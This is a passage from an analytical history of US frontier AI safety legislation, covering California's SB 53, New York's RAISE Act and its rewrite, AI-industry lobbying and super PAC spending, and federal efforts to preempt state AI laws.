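
Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. Anthropic (2025) contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That description fits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and customer checks reasonably well, but it is less fair to the bill's safety protocols, whose content the developer would mostly have chosen. Anthropic had also judged a year earlier that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

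SB 53 is close to half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It holds developers to plans they write themselves and leaves existing injury law in place, but unlike the proposal, it does not tie liability for a catastrophe to the quality of the plan. Anthropic had presented that liability as the reason companies would write good plans, so SB 53 lacks the incentive that Anthropic's argument depended on.

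In its endorsement, Anthropic also asked for developers to give more detail about their tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. The July text had required protocols to describe testing "in specific detail" and had let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer, but the September amendments had just removed both provisions. Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway, presumably because it thought the rest was worth having.

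On 11 August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom rather than to the legislature. In the letter, which never names SB 53, he asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, argued that federal bodies, unlike a state, could do tests that need secret information and national security expertise.

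In 2024, OpenAI had objected to any state law on frontier safety. It now accepted that California might have one, provided that companies could comply through the European code or an agreement with a federal agency to test their models. These two routes were far from equal. The European code calls for a safety framework and is tied to a binding law. A federal testing agreement need not require a company to publish anything or protect whistleblowers, and Lehane did not ask for either requirement. A company could have used such an agreement to avoid most of SB 53.

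Legislators added a small version of the idea after July. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if the standard is at least roughly as strict. A company that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard also violates the California law. European rules and private agreements don't qualify. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's request had some influence.

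In 2024 OpenAI had warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Lehane narrowed that warning in his letter, saying that "a liability regime" might push out startups. SB 53 creates no liability for disasters, and its July amendments had already exempted firms with less than $100 million in revenue. The objection was therefore out of date as applied to SB 53, though the letter may also have been aimed at other California bills. OpenAI said in its public post, *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, that large firms "can absorb those costs", so it was hardly claiming that compliance would cripple OpenAI itself.

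In the lists of positions they printed in July and September, legislative staff did not record Meta or Andreessen Horowitz, two of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047, as supporting or opposing SB 53. Their absence doesn't show that they had changed their minds, because a company can leave lobbying to a trade association, and several trade associations still opposed the bill.

### The trade associations

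In July the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Most of their letter was about particular clauses, and legislators made many of the changes they wanted. The September text merged two overlapping definitions of danger, left out risks from information that is already public, and counted only harm from a single incident. It also removed the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered, and let companies use their existing model cards as transparency reports. For the whistleblower provisions, the associations had suggested a new term covering both employees and contractors, but legislators gave them more than they had asked for by dropping contractors altogether.

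They failed to get a 60-day period for correcting violations, or a law based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which gives positions as of 9 September, still lists them as opponents, alongside the Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and others.

Several old arguments disappeared because the bill no longer contained a kill switch, a ban on release or a new regulator. The open-source objection narrowed to questions about who reports an incident when someone else has modified the model. The associations thanked Wiener for the change of approach.

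Other arguments carried over from SB 1047 although the text had changed. Chamber of Progress attacked SB 53's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". SB 1047 had such a threshold, but the July text of SB 53 did not, and the group may have been reading an earlier draft. It also wrote that developers would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario", when the bill only required them to describe how they assessed catastrophic risks. And it predicted that the uncertainty could push AI development "out of state or abroad", much as opponents had said of SB 1047, which included audits and a duty of care. This prediction is hard to take seriously as an estimate of the burden's effect, because it stayed the same after most of the burden was removed.

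The Senate's analysis reprinted this letter in September, after the amendments, still under arguments in opposition, so readers could easily mistake it for a response to the final bill. The analysis also quotes supporters praising the attorney general's power to update the definitions, a power legislators had just removed.

The associations also made a new argument, that disclosure itself was dangerous. They compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. The concern is sensible, but the July text already let companies redact whatever they needed to for their security. The September text addressed more of the concern by no longer requiring "specific detail".

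Critics repeated the objection to size thresholds from the debate over SB 1047. It was their strongest argument because no amendment had addressed it, but they did not say how the state should find dangerous small models without testing many more developers.

### Newsom signs

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September with 59 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The next day the Senate, which had unanimously approved a much smaller version, agreed to the new one by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

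Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California said the law would "help the state both boost innovation and protect public safety" and described its requirements as "commonsense guardrails". Gluck writes that Newsom also presented the law as a blueprint beyond California.

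Newsom complained that SB 1047 offered a false sense of security and did not consider whether AI was used in high-risk settings. Both complaints also apply to SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold, exempts laboratories with little revenue from its main duties, and applies regardless of setting. One could reply that a law that offers only information is less likely to create a false sense of security. Newsom had also wanted rules that could keep up with the technology. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

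## The RAISE Act in New York, 2025

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, when California's SB 53 was still a small bill about whistleblowers and a computing cluster. The RAISE Act kept SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which Wiener had given up. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of it with wording based on SB 53.

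### The bill's three versions

Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat with a master's degree in machine learning, introduced the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in the New York State Assembly on 5 March. Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. The table compares Bores's first text with the one the Assembly passed in June and with the amendments that followed the signing, which appear in the Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

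| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Third-party audit | Every year | None | None |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None | None |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | Not banned |
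| Incidents to report | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Same, plus critical harm itself | Mostly events that have already hurt someone |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty (first violation, later ones) | 5 percent, then 15 percent, of the cost of training compute | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

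The audits Bores proposed would have begun as soon as the law took effect, and developers would have had to publish redacted versions of the auditors' reports. Both terms were stricter than those in the audit clause California legislators briefly considered. New York's legislators dropped the audit requirement before the bill passed.

The June change to the penalties helped the largest developers most. It replaced a maximum of 5 percent of training costs for a first violation with a maximum of $10 million, which was lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million. For a developer that had just passed $100 million, the maximum doubled from $5 million to $10 million.

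Every version of the bill kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but the amended law narrowed the events that must be reported. If thieves copied the weights of a model that can help make a nerve agent, and nobody had used the copy yet, the June text would have required the developer to tell the attorney general and the state's emergency services division within 72 hours. Under the amended law, the developer has no duty to report the theft until somebody is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press found that New York made this change by copying 12 lines from California's law, and described the result as "an exercise in post-disaster documentation".

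### The arguments over the June bill

Bores said he wrote the bill because AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. He told Transformer that a company under pressure to meet profit targets or raise money is tempted to cut corners on its own safety plan, so the state should set a minimum that everyone has to meet.

Other supporters compared AI with familiar products. Gounardes asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags (Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). In a letter quoted by The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, a coalition promised the protections "we failed to enact when social media was first released to the public". More than 150 parents also wrote to Hochul. The social media comparison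 is a decent argument for acting early, but it may have given people the wrong idea of the bill. The bill dealt with disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cost a billion dollars, and it did nothing about how children use chatbots.

Chamber of Progress, the trade group that also opposed California's bills, told Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". This was the argument that the risks were speculative, though the group did not use the word "hypothetical". The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, ran advertisements warning that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". The bill applied only to developers who had spent $100 million on computing, so it could cause such losses only indirectly.

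The AI Alliance, which had opposed SB 1047, told legislators in June that the RAISE Act was "unworkable", according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. The Alliance also bought advertisements against the bill. The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* pointed out that the advertisements made the Alliance's member universities part of the campaign, although the bill exempted their academic research.

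Some critics predicted that developers would keep their most advanced models out of New York, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. This is a better version of the argument that regulation drives innovation away than the one Andreessen Horowitz used in 2024, because the RAISE Act covered frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, wherever the developer had its offices.

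Anthropic took no official position in June. But Jack Clark, a co-founder, wrote on X that the bill was too broad and that multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger "smaller companies". He also thought the definition of a safety incident was unclear and the 72-hour reporting deadline too short, so developers would file many unnecessary reports. Gounardes told TechCrunch that Clark's criticism "misses the mark", because he had designed the bill to exclude small companies. Bores replied that financial firms already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

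The sponsors were right about ordinary startups, though a laboratory covered by the bill could still have had almost no revenue to pay a fine with. Clark's complaint about the definition of an incident was stronger. A model doing something its user hadn't asked for counted as an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm, so a cautious lawyer could report a great deal.

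Legal scholars also disagreed. In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025), Kevin Frazier called for a more centralised approach. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), Peter Salib listed Frazier's objections: the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, the attorney general had limited resources, words like "unreasonable" were vague, and there might be too few auditors. The last objection no longer applied, because the bill that passed had no audit requirement. Salib granted that the others were not exactly wrong, but argued that they would count against almost any law. He thought critics should reject the bill only if they could describe a better one and had reason to expect Congress to pass it.

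Salib wrote for people who already wanted some law against AI catastrophes. His argument is hard for them to answer because Congress was not close to passing one and was instead debating a ban on state AI laws. It is much less persuasive to a group like Chamber of Progress, which saw no urgency.

### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can ask for changes to a bill that has already passed, and sign it once legislators promise to enact those changes the following year. In early December, Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with SB 53's, with minimal changes, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Her draft gave developers 15 days to report incidents and capped fines at $1 million.

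When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she issued a memorandum objecting that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That was a fair criticism of the bill's definition of an incident and perhaps of its ban on unreasonable risk. But it doesn't explain why she replaced a test based on training costs with one based on revenue, since the two are equally specific.

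City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what legislators won back in the negotiations. They restored the 72-hour deadline, which also starts once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", a requirement much like one that California legislators had removed from SB 53 in September. Large developers will fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee the law.

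The office can also write regulations and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This power could prove the legislators' most valuable gain, because it lets New York ask developers for more information without passing another law.

The bill's supporters lost the release ban and the test based on computing costs. Under that test, which was in the June bill, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue would have had the full set of duties. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's company, as a likely example. Supporters also lost a clause meant to reach companies like DeepSeek, which covered knowledge distillation, where a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. One of Lapowsky's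 sources said that by dropping this clause, Hochul's office had "let China off the hook".

Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". It is stricter than SB 53 on deadlines and repeat violations, but unlike SB 53 it does not protect whistleblowers. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Some supporters of the June bill blamed political donations for the rewrite. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, and the trade association Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000 for her. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no impact on government decisions. Because both sides raised money for her, the fundraisers alone can't explain why she chose California's text.

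### From patchwork to copying

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly because it would add to a patchwork of state laws. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company still preferred a single federal standard, but he called having similar laws in New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic also expressed support. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that both companies told The New York Times it was good for two large states to have similar laws.

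Anthropic could support the amended bill without changing its mind, because the amendments had raised the threshold, narrowed the definition of an incident and cut the fines. Of Clark's main complaints, only the 72-hour deadline remained. OpenAI's position had changed more than Anthropic's since 2024, though it had already asked California in August 2025 to align its rules with federal and European ones.

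Companies had argued against state laws on the grounds that they would create a patchwork of rules. Hochul used the same concern to support the RAISE Act, presenting it as "a unified benchmark" for the country's leading technology states, and Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

The switch makes some sense, because people who complain about a patchwork are objecting to differences between state laws, and there are two ways to remove those. Congress can override the states, or the states can copy one another. Salib had argued in June that other states could simply copy the RAISE Act, but California enacted its law first and New York copied that.

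Once one state has a law, any stricter clause in another state's bill would make the two states' rules differ. The patchwork argument therefore tends to favour whichever text becomes law first, whether or not it is good. If Hochul had signed the June bill that summer, the same argument would have supported a release ban in California, though the trade associations seem unlikely to have asked for one.

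Copying SB 53 would also have added little safety, because that law already bound the large developers. An identical law in New York would mainly have given a second attorney general the power to punish them. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's first draft and vetoing the bill, and complained that a law meant to be a floor had "suddenly become the ceiling".

The patchwork argument is strongest when two laws conflict. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Similarly, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders thought the argument was overblown because AI companies already comply with tougher European rules (TechCrunch).

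### Leading the Future and the Bores campaign

By December the fight had also moved into an election. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had launched a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group's other backers include the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Bores became one of its first targets when he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district.

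Leading the Future called the RAISE Act a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race. It told Newsday (2026) that it supports regulation but that Congress should lead. Yet Nathan Leamer, who runs its advocacy arm, Build American AI, told TechCrunch in November 2025 that existing law was enough and that Congress should block state rules even without new federal protections. Build American AI nevertheless backed an Illinois law in 2026.

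Leading the Future accepted the amended RAISE Act but kept attacking its author. OpenAI's president helped fund that campaign while the company praised the law.

The first advertisement, in December 2025, was about the bill. It warned of "a chaotic patchwork of state rules" and predicted that the law would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe". The second, in January, attacked Bores for his earlier job at Palantir, claiming he had made money building technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and sent a cease-and-desist letter. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that the group spent nearly $120,000 on the first advertisement and $326,000 on the second.

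The group's attack on Bores for working at Palantir was odd because Lonsdale, one of its funders, co-founded the company. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, answered that Lonsdale had given to its Republican affiliate, not to the affiliate spending against Bores.

In the passages that reporters quoted, neither advertisement disputed that AI could cause a catastrophe or explained why safety plans wouldn't help prevent one. The phrase about failing to keep people safe came closest to doing either. People had argued in letters for two years about whether these risks were real, but deportations were probably a more useful subject for advertising in a heavily Democratic district.

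Safety-aligned groups responded by raising money of their own. Public First, run by the former congressman Brad Carson, was set up to counter Leading the Future and received $20 million from Anthropic. Carson said it had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations, and described the contest as "two philosophical movements fighting it out". Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million.

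Groups with ties to Anthropic eventually spent $19.26 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8.15 million opposing him (AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*). Rivals also attacked Bores over his supporters' spending. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 with 35.0 percent of the vote, to 39.1 percent for Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted this among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores.

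The result is also poor evidence that the advertisements worked. Lasher was expected to win, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. AI was not a priority for most voters either, ranking 29th of 39 issues in a national survey by Blue Rose Research that Rogelberg cites.

Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, thought both sides were spending partly to send a signal to other politicians. If so, the signal was mixed, because a legislator thinking of sponsoring the next frontier bill could see that it might bring $8 million in attacks but also more than twice as much in support.

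## The attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 and early 2026

While New York's legislators were finishing the RAISE Act in the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from enforcing laws like it. On 22 May the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

### The moratorium and the broadband money

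The original clause barred states and cities from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. Before the vote, House members limited it to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted laws with criminal penalties (IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). Congress usually replaces the state laws it preempts with a federal rule, but the moratorium included none. The legal scholar Hung (2026) describes it as threatening "to erase the space for any local voice".

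Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, everything in such a bill must relate directly to the budget, and a plain ban on state laws doesn't. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. As Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* explains, his version added $500 million for AI infrastructure to a federal broadband programme called BEAD. Any state that wanted a share had to pause its AI rules. Cruz's committee stressed that states were free to refuse the money.

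How freely states could refuse the condition depended on how much money was at stake. Split evenly among fifty states, the new $500 million came to $10 million each, which a large state could easily turn down. But LawAI (2025), a legal research group, concluded that the condition as worded would most likely apply to all $42.45 billion in the programme, or about $850 million per state. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, approved the condition only if it was limited to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Even then, Cruz's own state, Texas, could have lost money because its Republican governor had just signed a broad AI law.

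In late June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year pause. It would spare some state laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of artists' voices. But critics pointed out that the pause could still apply to any of those laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn backed out, saying the text could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, proposed removing the whole provision, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so after 4 a.m. on 1 July.

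The margin exaggerates the opposition. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed. It also quoted Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, as saying that the moratorium had looked hours earlier as if it might survive. Many of the 99 senators who voted to remove the provision would probably have voted for Cruz's compromise, though opponents of preemption have cited the vote as a bipartisan consensus ever since.

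### Why the opposition was so broad

SB 1047's supporters had focused mostly on catastrophic risks. The moratorium threatened nearly every kind of state AI law, so people with little interest in those risks also had reasons to oppose it. Twenty-eight states had adopted more than 75 AI measures in 2025 by late June, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025).

Musicians wanted to keep the ELVIS Act. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Consumer groups and state attorneys general wanted to keep laws against scams and deepfakes. Many Republicans objected to Washington overriding the states, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a letter to Congress from most Republican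 governors. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists opponents ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

The same groups came back in November, when House Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill and Trump called for "one Federal Standard". The attorneys general of 36 states and territories, including Tennessee, Utah and Mississippi, urged Congress to refuse, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. More than 270 state lawmakers also opposed the moratorium, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*. Dozens of House Democrats objected too, in a letter published by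 Rep. Matsui's office (2025) that called SB 53 "a common-sense framework". Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the much stricter SB 1047, signed the letter. Congress passed the defence bill without a moratorium.

So SB 53 survived in 2025 partly because of people worried about chatbots, deepfakes or the powers of the states. Such a coalition is large but easy to split, because supporters of preemption can exempt the laws that most of its members care about. Cruz tried this by exempting laws that protect children and musicians. The White House's later proposals also made exceptions for child safety, but none for frontier AI laws.

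### The executive order

On 19 November, the day after Trump's call for a federal standard, his administration circulated a draft executive order. The draft, reproduced in *Rumored Trump EO*, described SB 53 as "complex and burdensome" and "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk, but offered no evidence that the risk was speculative. It also blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Opponents of frontier bills had been making both arguments since at least 2024, and now White House staff had written them into the draft order.

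The order Trump signed on 11 December contains neither passage. The table compares the draft with the final text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| | November draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Burdensome and based on speculation | Not mentioned |
| Regulatory capture | Blamed for state AI laws | Not mentioned |
| Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | Criticised | Criticised |
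| Laws the new litigation task force should challenge | State AI laws | State AI laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy |
| States that could lose some broadband money | Those whose laws the Commerce Department identifies | Those whose laws it identifies as "onerous" |
| Subjects left to the states in the planned proposal to Congress | None listed | Child safety, most rules on data centres, and state governments' own use of AI |

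The texts don't make clear why the White House cut the attack on SB 53, and the cut gave the law little protection. Both versions directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that make developers "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the Constitution, and SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Both also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. The exception for child safety limited only what the White House would propose to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

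Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* pointed out that a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The final order, like the draft, relies on lawsuits and pressure on funding. One of the order's grounds for suing was that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, an argument Andreessen Horowitz had made about SB 1047. A state that wanted to keep its law could fight in court and go without the money.

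### The March 2026 framework

Only Congress could give the White House the broad preemption it wanted. On 20 March 2026 the administration published its proposal, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes it as a non-binding list of recommendations.

The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those against fraud and those protecting children and consumers. They would also still control where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". They also could not penalise a developer for what someone else illegally did with its model.

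If Congress enacted this as written, developers would probably no longer have to follow SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since both regulate how companies develop frontier models. No federal duty would replace them, because the framework doesn't recommend requiring safety frameworks, incident reports or whistleblower protections. It also opposes any new federal body that could write rules for AI. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion" (EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026)).

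The White House recommended that national security agencies have the expertise to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan for "potential concerns". This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the draft order, four months earlier, that catastrophic risk was pure speculation. The recommendation is also weaker than SB 53, because the agencies would consult developers but developers would not have to tell them anything.

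### The case for preemption, premise by premise

On 28 January 2026, Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, and about 40 other organisations made the case for federal preemption in a letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*. The signatories included Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC that attacked Alex Bores, and trade associations that had opposed SB 53. They argued that differing state laws raise costs, which holds back American firms and helps foreign rivals. They added that a pause on state AI laws would not leave AI unregulated, because existing law would still apply.

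**Differing laws raise costs.** OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with "50 different sets of regulation". The coalition warned that companies would pass the cost of complying with differing state laws on to consumers, but it gave no figures and named no state law. The concern is reasonable for a company selling hiring software in every state, but much weaker for frontier developers, who in January 2026 faced two laws on catastrophic risk. New York was rewriting its law to match the other.

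The coalition also complained that "a small number of states" could set national standards, and Cruz's committee made this objection the centre of a fact sheet on the moratorium. That outcome would be nearly the opposite of a patchwork, since a company that follows California's rules everywhere has only one set of rules to follow. The objection is still fair, because Texans don't elect California's legislature. But Congress can overrule California whenever it agrees on its own standard, whereas under a moratorium no legislature would be setting rules for AI.

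Supporters of preemption argued that the costs of differing state laws slow American firms, and they talked mostly about startups. The American Innovators Network called the patchwork of state laws "a complete barrier to entry", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Americans for Prosperity and its allies conceded in their letter that large firms "may be able to absorb these costs". SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act put their main duties only on large firms, so the coalition had more or less conceded that the cost argument didn't apply to these two laws.

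Abiri (2025), a law professor, goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues that good regulation can speed up innovation. In one example, the British financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent with a "sandbox" in which firms test products under supervision. In another, IBM reported clearing data for use more than 50 percent faster after adopting common standards on where data came from. Neither example is strong evidence about frontier laws. A sandbox makes it easier to comply with existing rules, and the White House's own framework recommends sandboxes for AI. Abiri also acknowledges that American banking rules passed after the 2008 crisis added more than $50 billion a year in costs and hit small banks hardest.

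SB 53 has no approval step, so a developer can release a model as soon as it has published the required report. Compliance takes staff time but needn't delay a release by months.

**Slower American firms help China.** In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state laws could undermine national security. Abiri answers that giving up regulation to win such a race makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, regulation slows development enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first makes a country safer on balance.

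Abiri cites Stanford figures showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Techniques spread through publications, open models and researchers who change jobs. Abiri argues that if a lead lasts only months, it does not justify lasting risks. Someone who thinks the race is decisive could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, since a small delay matters most when the race is close. The figures show that leads are short, but not how much a country could do with one.

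Abiri shows that China slows its own companies down, contrary to what supporters of deregulation often assume. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment. This is a good reply to the claim that only America restricts its own companies, but it weakens Abiri's other argument because it shows that regulation can delay a company by half a year. The delay came from a review before release, which SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act never required.

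Abiri's most important objection is that if a company releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, it endangers Americans too, whichever country built it first. Safety rules could also reduce the chance that a rival steals a model. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, used the race argument against a moratorium more bluntly, saying it "would put us behind" by restricting what states can do (MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025)).

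**Existing law covers the harms.** The coalition was right that general laws would still apply, including to fraud committed with AI. The attorneys general, who enforce many of those laws, replied by listing gaps that states had recently had to fill, such as explicit deepfakes and software that landlords use to set rents.

The gap is wider for catastrophic risk, because general law doesn't require a developer to report that its model deceived it or to publish how it tests for dangerous abilities. In December 2025 a group of whistleblower organisations pointed out that SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law (Transparency International U.S., *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). The protection covers only some staff, but the organisations were right that workers who lose it can't count on existing law to replace it.

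### Preemption without a federal standard

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted much of the patchwork argument but still opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times article in June 2025, he called the motives behind it "understandable" but the measure "far too blunt an instrument", as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. He thought that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that a ten-year pause was therefore far too long. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with the states unable to act and no national policy. He asked Congress for a national transparency standard instead.

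Other companies supported preemption without making it conditional on such a standard. OpenAI argued in 2024 that frontier safety was a federal matter. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it asked for relief from state laws alongside a "voluntary partnership" between companies and the federal government. That month, Google asked for a national framework that would preempt state laws on frontier models. The moratorium included no federal safety duties, but it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Three months after the moratorium failed, Meta called SB 53, which the moratorium would have blocked, "a positive step".

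Supporters could say that they had to leave a full safety standard out of the budget bill because the Byrd Rule would have barred it. The Consumer Technology Association wrote that the moratorium would give Congress "the space to establish a rational, unified national framework". But the Byrd Rule didn't apply to the defence bill or to the coalition's January request. The coalition's members wanted preemption for "a limited period", but didn't say how long or what the eventual federal standard should require.

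Taking these steps in that order would also make a federal standard less likely. State laws give companies a reason to bargain with Congress, since a national rule would replace those laws. If Congress suspends the state laws first, the companies lose nothing by waiting, and anyone who wants no regulation can keep delaying. The whistleblower groups called preemption without standards "deregulation by another name". They also claimed that the same companies had consistently opposed federal legislation, but they gave no examples, and OpenAI had endorsed three modest federal bills in 2024.

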